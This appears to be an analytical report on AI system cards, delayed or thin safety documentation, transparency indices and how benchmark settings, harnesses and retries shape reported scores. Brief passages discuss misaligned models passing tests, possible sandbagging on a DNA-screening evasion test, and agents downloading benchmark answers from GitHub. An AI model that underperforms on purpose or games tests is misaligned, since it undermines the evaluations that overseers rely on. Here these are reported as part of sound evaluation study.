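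Other entries changed how readers should interpret results. Six days after the launch, OpenAI added a warning to the alignment section that the absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in every setting. It also removed a chart it considered confusing. It later added appendices on GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna, and a set of always-on agents called dots. By October, the card was quite different from the launch-day version but had the same title and publication date.

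Changelogs don't record every change. OpenAI notes that its scores for older models may come from later versions of those models and may differ from those it published at launch. Two cards can therefore give different scores for the same named model without either being wrong.

### Does length hide the evidence?

Samadi argues that length can make a document harder to understand. The Muse Spark report has appendices, scorecards and confidence intervals, and a reader may become confident before understanding how limited the comparisons are. Samadi would prefer a report to clearly connect each test result to the relevant threshold, the safeguard and the decision to release.

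Campsie and colleagues make the related complaint that two releases can each have long tables of results but few directly comparable tests in common. Extra pages do not help a customer choose between two models if the developers measured different things.

Developers can reduce the problem with a good summary, and recent summaries are fairly frank. On the first page of its two-page summary for Fable 5, Anthropic acknowledges that its judgment about new kinds of biological weapons is "much less clear" than for previous models, and that some responses to users who discuss suicide got worse. OpenAI states in the Astra card's opening overview that the model has become harder to monitor. Readers still have to search for the evidence behind these findings.

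A summary can still leave readers with the wrong impression. In *Claude Mythos*, a review of the Mythos Preview card, Mowshowitz reprints an exchange between Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that warns of the dangers of advanced AI, and Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee who had worked on the card. Soares, who had read the card quickly, objected that its repeated praise of the model's alignment was misleading. Thomas replied that the card had signposted its main warning, that present methods will not be enough for superintelligent systems, relatively well, though his own drafts had been blunter. The introduction supports Thomas on the warning's placement. On page 10, Anthropic calls Mythos Preview its best-aligned model and also warns that its methods could easily prove inadequate for much more advanced systems. Soares also suggested a disclaimer that nobody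 understands what goes on inside the model. Thomas replied that he disagreed with Soares on the substance and that the card's wording was not the main issue, so a shorter card would not have settled their disagreement.

The argument for detailed system cards is that specialists can use them to find problems. Mowshowitz thought a model would have great difficulty hiding a severe fault from so many different tests and so many people looking at the results, unless it had learned the right strategy during training. He thought fairly simple strategies could get a misaligned model through every test.

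His review illustrates both the value of detail and the trouble with it. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview did worse than two older Claude models on a test of evading screening of synthetic DNA orders. Mowshowitz thought the next sentence should have addressed whether the model had underperformed on purpose. He could raise this only because Anthropic had published the result. The card does have a section on sandbagging, but it begins on page 103, more than 70 pages after the start of the section with the screening test.

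Even specialists do not read every part of a system card. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (2026) says he tried to skip material that has to be in the card "in case something goes wrong" but looks exactly as expected. This is sensible, since Free Systems lists seven Claude models released between April and September 2026. But an error in a routine section could go unnoticed for longer than one in a new section, so the argument that many experts check these documents is strongest for the new parts.

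A long system card can still omit decisive information. After reading the biology results for Mythos 5.2, Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic that the model had not reached the higher risk level, but complained that the company had not made clear what result would have changed its decision. Anthropic could have explained this in a few sentences. Without that explanation, a specialist can check each score but not the conclusion drawn from them.

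Developers have tried to make the cards easier to use. OpenAI moved its assessment of the most severe risks from page 71 in the GPT-6 Astra card to near the front of the GPT-6.2 card, directly after the overview and short sections on training and internal use. Anthropic now writes parts of its risk assessment as a list of changes since the previous one, an approach that Mowshowitz welcomed because the company publishes so often. For GPT-6.1 Terra, in October 2026, OpenAI issued the *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) instead of a new card. These updates spare regular readers a lot of repetition, but newcomers also have to find and read the earlier document.

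## Documents that come late, stay thin or never appear

Anthropic published its long system cards together with the models. Other developers have made new models available weeks before publishing a card, published only a few pages, or published no card at all. The clearest cases are from 2025, the last year in which no American law required developers to publish a document at release.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro

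Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a model card, claiming the model "leads common benchmarks by meaningful margins". The announcement did not contain the word "safety", according to *Google breaks its promises*, an issue of the newsletter Transformer from soon after the launch. On April 2 a spokesperson told Fortune that Google had tested the model before release and that documentation was "forthcoming". A week later Google still had not published a card, Nolan and Kahn (2025) reported in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*.

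Google published the six-page card on April 16, three weeks after the launch. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a think tank, called it "meager" and complained that it lacked important safety results, such as details of attempts to trick the model into giving bioweapon instructions. *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025) reports that Bankston thought Google might not have finished its safety tests, or might have finished them and decided to hold back the results until all its users had the model. Google's statement of April 2 fits the second explanation better, but outsiders could not check the statement.

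Google promised in its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) to publish a detailed technical report once per model family, after general availability. A longer report appeared in late June, about three months after the public could first use the model. Bankston worried that "once per family" might leave out versions that Google later tunes for coding or cybersecurity, which can behave quite differently from the original.

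Critics thought the delay broke three promises. At the White House in July 2023, Google and other companies had agreed to publish reports on all major public releases more powerful than the existing state of the art. The reports were to include safety evaluations, significant limitations and the results of adversarial testing. Google made similar promises under a G7 code of conduct in October 2023 and at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024. None of the three promises set a deadline in days or weeks. Google said it was "inaccurate" to suggest that it had reneged.

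In August, 60 British lawmakers called the delay "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public" in an open letter published by the campaign group PauseAI. Google DeepMind replied that it was keeping its commitments and that the UK AI Security Institute had tested Gemini 2.5, as Nolan (2025) reported in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*. Fortune had asked in April about the institute's involvement and had received no answer.

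OpenAI and Meta, like Google, left gaps in their documentation that spring. OpenAI released Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports, weeks before publishing its system card. Meta's April card for Llama 4 was about as short as Google's.

### GPT-4.1 and the meaning of "frontier"

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on April 14, 2025, and said it would not publish a card for it. A spokesperson explained to TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 "is not a frontier model" (*OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report*, 2025). OpenAI pointed out that its reasoning models o3 and o4-mini did better on many benchmarks.

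This argument is reasonable up to a point. If a developer has tested a stronger model and found the risks acceptable, a weaker one probably adds little danger. The White House pledge also covered only models that advanced the state of the art, so OpenAI arguably had not committed to publishing a report on GPT-4.1. However, the pledge almost certainly covered Gemini 2.5 Pro.

But a model can be weaker than another on most benchmarks and still be better at something dangerous. OpenAI also advertised GPT-4.1 as more capable than GPT-4o, which had a system card and a medium risk rating. Kahn and Nolan point out that, without a report, nobody outside OpenAI could know whether GPT-4.1 had crossed a threshold that GPT-4o had not. OpenAI could have answered that question with a page or two comparing GPT-4.1 and o3 on the same risk tests.

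### "Experimental" and "preview"

Tulsee Doshi, who leads Google's product work on Gemini, first explained the missing card by saying that 2.5 Pro was still "experimental" and that a full safety report would come when it was widely available. Techsoma reported that Google's most recent model card, for Gemini 1.5 Pro, was more than a year old. The "experimental" label can't be the whole explanation, because Gemini 2.0 Flash had no card either, although Google had made it generally available in February.

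Developers have some reason to wait before publishing detailed results, because an experimental model may change every few weeks and the results would then describe a version that nobody uses any more. But labels such as "experimental" describe how finished a product is and are a poor guide to how many people can use it. By mid-April Google was calling the model a "preview", had opened it to the public with some limits on use, and was offering it widely to American college students. A harmful answer does the same damage whatever the label. The British lawmakers asked Google to count a model as deployed from the moment the public can use it, so that the choice of label would not affect the deployment date.

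Since then, developers have published cards for preview models. Google released Gemini 3 Pro in preview on November 18, 2025, and Google DeepMind's list of model cards gives that day as the card's latest update, so the card must have existed by then. Claude Mythos Preview also came with a full card, although only selected partners could use the model.

### xAI before Grok 4.6

xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a system card, as Nolan (2025) reported in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2025) listed the missing card among the reasons developers would hesitate to build on Grok. Samuel Marks, a researcher at the rival company Anthropic, argued that xAI's case was worse than Google's or OpenAI's, because those companies at least tested their models before release and documented what they found. Dan Hendrycks, a safety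 adviser to xAI, replied that it was "false" to suggest the company had run no tests for dangerous capabilities. Futurism reported both statements and concluded that it was impossible to know who was right. xAI published a short card for Grok 4 that August.

Grok 4.6, the first Grok model that Campsie and colleagues considered extensively documented, followed on August 12, 2026, almost three years after the original Grok. Its model card is less flattering than the launch post. *Introducing Grok 4.6* (SpaceXAI, 2026), published under the company's new name, opens with charts covering five benchmarks. On one of them, Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, Grok 4.6 ties with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 61, one point behind Claude Fable 5.

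The launch post's charts leave out Terminal-Bench 3.0. *Grok 4.6 Scores 26% and 88% on the Same Benchmark Line* (Owen, 2026) reports that the card lists Grok 4.6 at 26.0% on that test, well below Fable 5 (34.1%), GPT-5.6 Sol (34.6%) and Claude Opus 5 (43.5%). Grok ran at a lower effort setting than its rivals, according to a footnote in the card, which may explain part of the gap. A customer who saw only the charts would have missed both the weak score and the footnote.

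### Why a few weeks matter

The launch post reaches journalists and customers when interest in the model is highest. The newsletter Transformer was scathing about the missing safety information for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but in the same issue it called the model the world's best "by many accounts and benchmarks". Gemini 2.5 Pro had gained that reputation before Google published a model card.

OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini on April 16, the same day Google's card came out, so the comparison in Google's March claim had just gone out of date when readers could use the card to check it. Journalists also had newer models to write about. When late evidence is weaker than a developer's launch claim, it will probably get much less coverage than the claim did.

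Customers are in a similar position. A company that built a product on Gemini 2.5 Pro in the model's first week had to choose it based on Google's announcement, any outside tests available by then, and its own trials. If the June report had revealed a serious weakness, the company would have had to rebuild the product or accept the risk.

An early card with mistakes can still serve users better than a late one, though avoiding mistakes is the best argument for waiting. OpenAI took almost as long to correct the HealthBench scores in its GPT-6 Astra card as Google took to publish any card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but Astra's users had the rest of the card in the meantime.

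### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, by researchers at Stanford, MIT, Princeton and other universities, gives a broader picture of these gaps than individual cases can. It scores AI companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company publishes the code and prompts behind its capability tests. Other indicators cover topics ranging from the sources of training data to the number of users. Two researchers independently score each company on every indicator and discuss any disagreements. The company can then contest the result.

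| Edition | Companies | Where the information came from | Mean score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | Public documents, collected by the researchers | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | Reports written by the companies | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | Seven company reports; the researchers collected the rest | 41 | 95 |

The mean scores rose and then fell, which suggests that companies became more open and then less so, but the method changed each time. In 2024 the researchers began asking companies for reports. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) found that companies used these reports to disclose previously unpublished information on an average of 16.6 indicators, which accounts for much of the rise.

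*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the third edition, replaced 55 of the indicators, revised 36 and kept nine unchanged, and it made several of them stricter. The four companies new to the index, DeepSeek (32), Alibaba (26), xAI (14) and Midjourney (14), all scored below the average. The other nine averaged about 49. The fall in the average score from 58 therefore comes partly from stricter indicators and partly from a different group of companies.

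Other evidence also points to a real decline. AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that the share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74% to 30%. The scores also depend on how much work a company puts in. In 2025, they rose by almost ten points on average after companies responded to the first version.

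The index finds that companies report results far more often than they let others check them. In the 2025 edition, 12 of the 13 companies published capability evaluations when they released their model, but only AI21 Labs and IBM also published the code and prompts that an outsider would need to repeat them. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the test questions, which OpenAI had at least tried to estimate for GPT-3 in 2020.

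Companies disclosed less about risk. Only AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI published results of risk tests when they released their models. xAI, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each got one of the four points for capabilities. Anthropic and OpenAI each got three of the five points for risks, Google got one and xAI got none. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that developers of frontier models still rarely report results on benchmarks for responsible AI.

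Companies scored lowest on training data, earning an average of 15% of the points for describing its size, languages, subjects and availability. Eight of the 13 earned none. Wan and colleagues give plausible reasons for the difference: good test scores help sell a model, while details about training data can help the other side in a copyright lawsuit. Without those details, readers cannot judge how much contamination may have raised the scores.

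The index awards points for disclosure, regardless of the quality of the results. IBM scored 95 because it published a great deal about its Granite model. A company can earn the point for capability evaluations by publishing a table that makes its product look good.

### What the law requires at release

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish a transparency report before or when they deploy a new frontier model. The report must include the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses and any restrictions on use. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. Developers can include all this in a model card or system card. The law counts a model as deployed once third parties can use it, unless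 the access is mainly for developing or evaluating the model, so most public previews would probably count. Large developers face penalties of up to $1 million per violation. In the European Union, developers of new general-purpose models have had to publish a summary of their training data since August 2025, but most of the technical documentation goes to regulators and business customers. New York's RAISE Act will require large developers to publish safety frameworks from January 2027.

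Practice has improved since spring 2025, though SB 53 may not be the main reason. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all released models within about a week in September 2026, and the Free Systems collection has a card for each of them. But OpenAI had published a system card with GPT-4 in 2023, and Google had a card ready for Gemini 3 Pro before SB 53 took effect. xAI is the most likely example of a company that changed because of the law, since it published its first extensive card seven months after the law took effect, but pressure from customers and critics could also explain the change. In the European Union, companies that signed the voluntary code of practice scored slightly higher on the 2025 index, mostly because they disclosed more about matters such as usage policies.

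SB 53 does not require benchmark scores for general abilities or the settings used to produce them, so a six-page document like Google's could comply if it summarized the risk assessments. The law applies only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Of the 13 companies in the 2025 index, only IBM and Writer disclosed how much computation their final training run used. When a developer releases a model without a card, outsiders may therefore be unable to tell whether the developer has broken the law.

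## The settings behind a score and how often they are left out

To produce a score, a developer has to choose the benchmark version, the prompt, the harness and its tools, the reasoning effort, the token and time limits, the hardware and the grader. It may also repair tests it considers faulty. Each of these choices can raise or lower the score.

Scores also vary by chance, so the effect of a setting has to be compared with the variation between repeated runs of the same test. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems from real software projects. With the setup unchanged, the pass@1 score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on the run.

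### Benchmark version and prompt

Fable 5 scored about 50 points lower on Terminal-Bench 3.0 than on the easier version 2.1. A reader who overlooked the version number could mistake the lower score for a failure of the model.

Smaller benchmark updates also matter. People and language models reviewed the tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 before its release, but *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found problems in 28 of the 89 tasks. Some had instructions that did not match their tests, some relied on a software package or website that had changed since the release, and others allowed too little memory or time. The maintainers published the repaired tasks as version 2.1 in May 2026.

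Buchanan and colleagues then ran 19 pairings of model and harness on both versions. The ranking stayed much the same, but some pairings moved by up to three places. Claude Opus 4.6 running in Anthropic's own harness, Claude Code, gained the most, 12.1% according to Terminal-Bench (2026). The two weakest pairings scored lower on the repaired version. Most of the repaired tasks were hard ones that weak models rarely solve, and some of the repairs made the tests stricter.

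Terminal-Bench has since moved to version 4.0 and now numbers its releases so that developers know what to do with old scores. A move from 4.0.0 to 5.0.0 would require them to rerun their models, a move to 4.1.0 would require them to regrade the existing answers, and a move to 4.0.1 would leave the old scores valid. This helps readers only if developers print the full version number.

The prompt includes the instructions, any worked examples and the required answer format. When Sclar and colleagues changed only the formatting of prompts, such as spacing and punctuation, the accuracy of Llama-2-13B varied by up to 76 points (*Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, 2023). That is an extreme result from an old, small model, and current models probably vary much less.

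A mismatch in format can still ruin a good model's score. In ScreenSpot-Pro, for example, a model has to locate a button or icon in a screenshot. Meta's *Muse Spark Eval Methodology* says that Google's Gemini gives the vertical coordinate first, so Meta had to read its answers in that order. Meta also suspected that Grok 4.2 used a different scale for its coordinates, so it left out Grok's score until it could check.

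### Harness and tools

Researchers disagree about how much the harness matters. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026) reports that Terminal-Bench's creators measured Claude Opus 4.5 at 52.1% in one harness and 57.8% in another, and that the lower-scoring run used 65 times as many input tokens. *Position* (2026), a paper on coding benchmarks, cites reports that the same model's score on SWE-bench Verified differed by 4 to 10 points between standard and custom harnesses. It argues that such scores measure the model and harness together.

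Many of these comparisons rest on a single run of each setup, so part of the difference may be chance. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran seven models in three harnesses and repeated some runs with nothing changed. On the 45 hardest SWE-bench Verified tasks, switching harnesses changed the outcome of about 13% of tasks, and rerunning the same setup also changed about 13%. On a larger set of 445 tasks, they could rule out a difference of more than 5 points in eight of twelve comparisons. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) similarly reports that, for three models, the harness explained 0.3% of the variation in success, compared with 2.7% for differences between models and 32% for differences between tasks.

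Both papers also found exceptions. In SWE-Bench Pro V2, the model Inkling scored 5.8 to 7.5 points lower in one harness than in the other two. Liu and Han found that Qwen3.8-27B scored 8 to 9 points lower in the harness OpenCode, which does not continue a response that has hit the output limit. But on the hardest tasks, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 14 points higher in OpenCode than in another harness.

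Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, found a larger effect when a model was limited to a small context window of 20,480 tokens. The model solved 72 of 169 tasks with a harness that shortened old tool results and intervened when the model got stuck, compared with 43 without these features. Developers usually test flagship models with much larger context windows, so this effect should be smaller for them. But a reader who doesn't know which harness was used can't tell whether a score comes from one of the exceptional pairings of model and harness.

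Tools can give a model access to a benchmark's answers, so a score "with tools" depends partly on how carefully the developer blocked them. Liu and Han initially let models use the internet on SWE-bench Verified, and in 71% of the DeepSeek and Qwen trials the model downloaded the fix from GitHub. They discarded those runs and cut off internet access. Developers have the same problem with Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions, because some websites discuss the questions. Meta blocked four sites. Anthropic blocked a list of sites, which it printed in an appendix to the Fable 5 card, and had another model search the transcripts for copied answers.

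### Reasoning effort, limits and hardware

When OpenAI launched o3-mini in January 2025, it reported scores of 60.0% on AIME 2024 at low reasoning effort and 87.3% at high effort. Raising the effort setting makes less difference as a model approaches the maximum score. On the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, Anthropic measured Mythos 5 at 98.3% at low effort and 99.8% at each of the next three levels. The average attempt used about 42,000 tokens at low effort and 100,000 at the highest of these four levels.

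Time limits can matter just as much. In the tests by Buchanan and colleagues, more than half of the failed trials on Terminal-Bench 2.1 ran out of time. At the standard limit, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher in Codex, OpenAI's harness, than in Terminus-2, the benchmark's default. Codex's lead came mainly from working faster, so most of it disappeared when the researchers allowed up to 32 times as long. For the smaller GPT-5.4 mini, the lead shrank from 30 points to 5.

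This helps explain why studies of harnesses disagree. The gap for GPT-5.4 came from a time limit, Qwen's poor result in OpenCode coincided with a limit on output length, and Lewis's model had too little room for its input. Changing the harness seems to affect results much less when models don't run into limits like these. Terminal-Bench 4.0 now allows eight hours for every task, and the strongest models rarely run out of time.

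Hardware limits have a smaller but measurable effect. Anthropic's *Quantifying Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evals* compared Terminal-Bench 2.0 scores under six resource settings, using the same model, harness and tasks. The score was 6 points higher with no limits than with the strictest ones. On one task, which involves fitting a statistical model, some AI models start by installing several large software packages. This works with enough memory, but under a tight limit the system stops the task before the AI model has tried to solve it. On SWE-bench, whose tasks need fewer resources, five times the memory added only 1.54 points. Anthropic concluded that readers should be skeptical of leads below 3 points unless the setups are documented and match.

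### Graders and repaired tests

Many benchmarks use another language model to grade answers. DRACO, a set of 100 research tasks from the search company Perplexity, originally used Gemini 3 Pro as its grader. That model was no longer available when Anthropic tested Mythos 5, so Anthropic used its own Claude Opus 4.6. The DRACO paper had found that changing the grader can shift scores by 10 to 25 points without changing how the systems rank. Anthropic therefore warned that Mythos 5's score of 86.4% is not directly comparable with the scores in the paper. On Humanity's Last Exam, Anthropic also graded with Claude Opus 4.6, while Meta followed the official protocol and used OpenAI's o3-mini.

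A scoring formula can also need correcting. In GraphWalks, a model gets a large network of points and has to find, for example, those a certain number of steps from the start. Sometimes there are none, and the published rule gave a model 0 for correctly returning an empty list. Anthropic gives it full marks. Anthropic also reworded the prompt to make clear that the model should return only points at exactly the given distance, not closer ones.

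Both changes are sensible, but they make the scores harder to compare with scores computed under the published rule. If 1% of the problems had an empty answer, a perfect model could score at most 99% under that rule. Mythos 5 scored 99.96% on one part of the benchmark. Anthropic does not give the share of problems with empty answers, so readers cannot work out how much the correction added.

Meta repaired the tests for five of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, which can add at most one point to the score. For three of them, even the benchmark's own reference solution failed, and Meta followed Google's earlier practice in fixing them. The other two failed because of internet access issues on Meta's machines. Meta also repaired one of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, which can add at most 1.1 points. It named every repaired problem, so outsiders can check or undo the repairs.

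Repairs can have a much larger effect when the old tests rejected correct solutions. Buchanan and colleagues found five such Terminal-Bench tasks, which models solved at most 15% of the time before the repairs and more than half the time afterwards. These five accounted for about 63% of the total change in pass rates on the repaired tasks.

### Terminal-Bench 2.1 in the Fable 5 system card

For Mythos 5 and Fable 5, Anthropic switched its Terminal-Bench harness from Terminus-2 to mini-SWE-agent, a simple harness with a single command-line tool. Anthropic said that the way Terminus-2 waits for commands to finish led to 2.7 times as many timeouts at "xhigh" effort, which made the scores noisier. It kept the benchmark's standard time limits but let each task use up to three times the specified memory.

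The explanation fits what Buchanan and colleagues found about slow harnesses, but readers can't tell how many points the switch added. Anthropic gave the ratio of timeouts but not their number, and it published no Terminus-2 score for either new model. It also measured the ratio at xhigh effort, whereas the published Claude scores come from high effort, the level below.

The memory ceiling probably mattered less. In its hardware tests, Anthropic had found that tripling the ceiling on version 2.0 cut system errors from 5.8% to 2.1% but did not clearly raise scores. Anthropic had also already used the same ceiling to test Claude Opus 4.6.

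The score reported for a rival's model can depend heavily on the setup. For example, Anthropic's card gives three scores for GPT-5.5, and Google's score table for Gemini 3.5 Flash gives a fourth.

| Source of the GPT-5.5 score | Harness | Effort | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public leaderboard, reprinted by Google | Terminus-2 | Not stated | 78.2% |
| Harbor, which maintains the leaderboard | mini-SWE-agent | xhigh | 81% |
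| Anthropic's own run | mini-SWE-agent | xhigh | 83% |
| Fable 5 card, tester not named | Codex | Not stated | 83.4% |

Harbor and Anthropic used the same model, harness and effort level but differed by two points, so either the machines or chance caused the difference. Anthropic's mini-SWE-agent run came within half a point of the Codex score, which suggests that its new harness did not disadvantage GPT-5.5 much. Fable 5's lead would grow from 0.9 points to 6.1 if it were measured against the lowest of the four scores.

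Anthropic deserves some credit here, because it published enough detail for readers to notice these problems.

### The Evaluation Cards audit

One careful section in a system card is weak evidence of how most scores are reported. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) examines reporting on a much larger scale, combining results from many sources on one website and flagging missing information. The project is separate from the similarly named EvalCards.

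The results come from a shared database, which *Every Eval Ever* (2026) describes as a response to the incompatible formats in which testers save their scores. People add records by converting logs from testing software, copying leaderboards automatically or contributing results directly. On June 4, 2026, the database covered 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and roughly 102,000 results from 30 organizations.

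Reuel and colleagues sorted evaluation results into 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric. For each one, a program checked whether the record gave the temperature (which controls how random the model's word choices are) and the maximum output length. For tests of agents, it also checked for the harness, the test plan and the limits on the run. A result failed the check if any required field was empty.

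By this measure, 96.5% of the results lacked at least one basic setting. Output length was missing from 95.6% and temperature from 93.9%. No agent test had a recorded plan or limits. Of the 213 results for GPT-5, 202 lacked at least one basic setting.

The audit also compared developers with outside testers on 180 model-benchmark pairs that both had reported. The outside testers' records contained an average of 16.6% of the basic fields, compared with 0.0% for the developers' records.

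Missing settings make it hard to explain why scores disagree. Three organizations reported scores from 84.7% to 98.9% for GPT-5 on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. In 94 of 181 groups of results that came from more than one organization, the scores differed by more than 5% of the scale. Different settings are a likely cause, but nobody can confirm this from records that leave the settings out.

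By November 2026, EvalEval's live site, *Evaluation Cards*, covered 134,652 combinations, and 78% of them were missing at least one setting. Output length was missing from 77%, and temperature and similar settings were missing from 76%.

This doesn't necessarily mean that developers have become more open, since 92% of the site's results come from third parties. The collection also more than doubled in size, and the site now describes its measure differently, as disclosure of "every setup item that applies". If the June results were all still there and unchanged, about two-thirds of the added results would lack a setting, and the whole improvement would be due to the additions being better documented.

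### Settings that developers state only in PDFs

The audit counts a setting as missing when its field in the database is empty, even if the developer stated the setting in a PDF that nobody copied into the record. Reuel and colleagues acknowledge that the database does not include every public result, and they do not describe a general search of developers' PDFs. EvalEval asks developers to submit the temperature, output length, harness and limits.

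Covering PDFs would have changed at least one of the audit's findings. The audit found no limits recorded for any agent test, but Google had already published one in May. *Model Evaluation* (2026), Google's methodology note for Gemini 3.5 Flash, gives a maximum of 100 steps for OSWorld-Verified, a test of computer use.

However, the PDFs would only partly fill in the two most basic fields, temperature and maximum output length. Meta's note on Muse Spark gives neither. Google says it used default sampling settings, which an outsider can reproduce as long as Google does not change the defaults. Anthropic's Fable 5 card, published after the audit's June snapshot, also refers to default settings and adds token limits for some benchmarks. The 0.0% therefore understates how much developers disclose, but a search of their PDFs would probably still leave many of these fields blank.

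Testing software often saves the temperature and output length automatically, so results converted from its logs include those settings. If the developers' scores mostly came from published tables, some of the 16.6-point gap between developers and outsiders reflects how the results entered the database.

The two basic fields are also a poor guide to which settings matter for current models. A record can pass the check for an ordinary question-and-answer test without giving the reasoning effort. None of the three harnesses that Liu and Han tested sets a temperature, so the model runs at its provider's default. Meta's unusually detailed note would fail the audit's check, which a record could pass by giving just two numbers.

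The 96.5% is best read as a finding about machine-readable records. Databases and leaderboards usually give a score without its settings. Researchers would have to read a large sample of release documents by hand to find out how often developers omit the settings entirely.

### What a full methodology note contains

Meta and Google both published separate notes on their testing methods. Their entries for Terminal-Bench are quite different.

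| Setting | Meta, Muse Spark | Google, Gemini 3.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark version | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| Harness | Own harness with one command-line tool | Terminus-2 |
| Reasoning effort | Highest | Not stated |
| Time limit | Not stated | Not stated |
| Hardware | 6 processor cores, 8 GB of memory | Not stated |
| Attempts per task | 15 | Not stated for this test |
| Temperature | Not stated | Default |
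| Maximum output length | Not stated | Not stated |
| Repaired tests | One, named | None mentioned |

An outsider could reproduce Meta's setup fairly closely, but would have to rebuild the harness from a short description. Google's harness is public, but its entry omits more details, which an outsider would have to guess.

A bare table of scores can leave out how the model was tested. When Dhar and colleagues filled in their EvalCard for Qwen3-4B-Base, the entry for LiveCodeBench v5, a programming benchmark, had a score of 21.3 but no metric or description of the prompt, so a reader can't tell whether the model had one attempt at each problem or several. For OLMo 2, a small open model from the Allen Institute for AI, they found a metric for each of the nine benchmarks of ability. The GSM8K entry gives a score of 85.1, measured by exact match, with eight worked examples that include the reasoning.

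### Why developers leave settings out

Developers rarely explain why they omit settings, so their reasons are partly guesswork. Lack of space is a fair reason to keep the full list out of a launch post, where a table with ten settings for each score would be unreadable. But the most important settings fit in a few words, as the OLMo card shows, and a developer can link to a separate note for the rest, so lack of space is a weak excuse for omitting settings altogether.

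Secrecy may explain some of the omissions. Google tested Gemini on SWE-Bench Pro with an internal version of Antigravity, its programming product, and a company may not want to publish a harness it is still developing. It also can't publish the full prompts if the test questions are private. But secrecy is a poor reason to omit an effort level or a time limit.

Many of the remaining gaps are probably due to habit. Multiple-choice tests have few settings to report beyond the prompt, and developers have kept the same style of table for agent tests, which have many more. Coding leaderboards have encouraged this by ranking entries under the model's name alone, but that is starting to change. Epoch AI's *Terminal-Bench* page reports results for each combination of model and agent, and Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* leaderboard lists both the model (GPT-6 Astra) and the agent (Codex CLI) for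 its top score of 87.4%.

A developer could also leave out a setting because it flatters the model. Outsiders usually can't distinguish this from carelessness.

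## Qualifiers attached to headline scores

Developers publish many of the conditions behind their scores, but often put them away from the number, in a footnote, a caption, an appendix or the lighter part of a bar in a chart. The model may have had several attempts, the developer may have left out some tasks or tested a different version from the one it sells, or outsiders may be unable to rerun the test. Extra attempts alone can raise a score by more than the usual gap between two leading models.

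### Several attempts at the same task

To measure pass@k, a developer could give a model exactly k attempts at each task and count the tasks with at least one success, but the result would depend heavily on chance. OpenAI's 2021 paper on Codex, an early programming model, popularized a steadier method. The developer makes n attempts at each task, where n is at least k, and counts the correct ones, c. The estimate for that task is:

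1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the chance that k attempts, picked at random from the n, are all wrong. Suppose a model solves a task in 3 of 10 attempts. There are 210 ways to pick four of the ten, and 35 of them contain no success, so the estimate of pass@4 is 1 − 35/210, or 83%. The benchmark score is the average of these estimates over all tasks.

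The number of attempts makes a large difference. A model with a 50% chance of success on each attempt has a 94% chance of succeeding at least once in four (1 − 0.5⁴), if the attempts are independent.

Allowing several attempts often raises a score less than it would if every task were equally hard, because a model tends to fail the same tasks every time. In its post on GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI gives results on SRE-Bench, which tests whether a model can work out how a program functions without its source code. The older GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% of the tasks in one attempt. With that same chance of success on every task, it would have solved about 96% within four attempts, but it solved only 68.7%. Astra's score rose from 88.0% with one attempt to 99.2% with four. OpenAI put the single-attempt scores in its table and the four-attempt scores only in the text, which is the more cautious choice.

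Pass@k also assumes that someone can recognize the correct attempt. A programmer with a good set of tests can do this, but a person with four different answers to a medical question usually can't. Majority voting avoids the problem by submitting the most common answer. For a question with two possible answers and an odd number of independent votes n, each with a chance p of being right, the chance that the majority is right is:

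Σ C(n, i) pⁱ (1−p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, for i from (n+1)/2 to n

If each vote has a 60% chance of being correct, the chances of exactly three, four and five correct votes out of five are 34.6%, 25.9% and 7.8%, so the majority is right 68% of the time. With 65 votes, it would be right about 95% of the time. Voting lowers accuracy when the model is usually wrong. If each vote has a 40% chance of being correct, a majority vote of five is right only 32% of the time.

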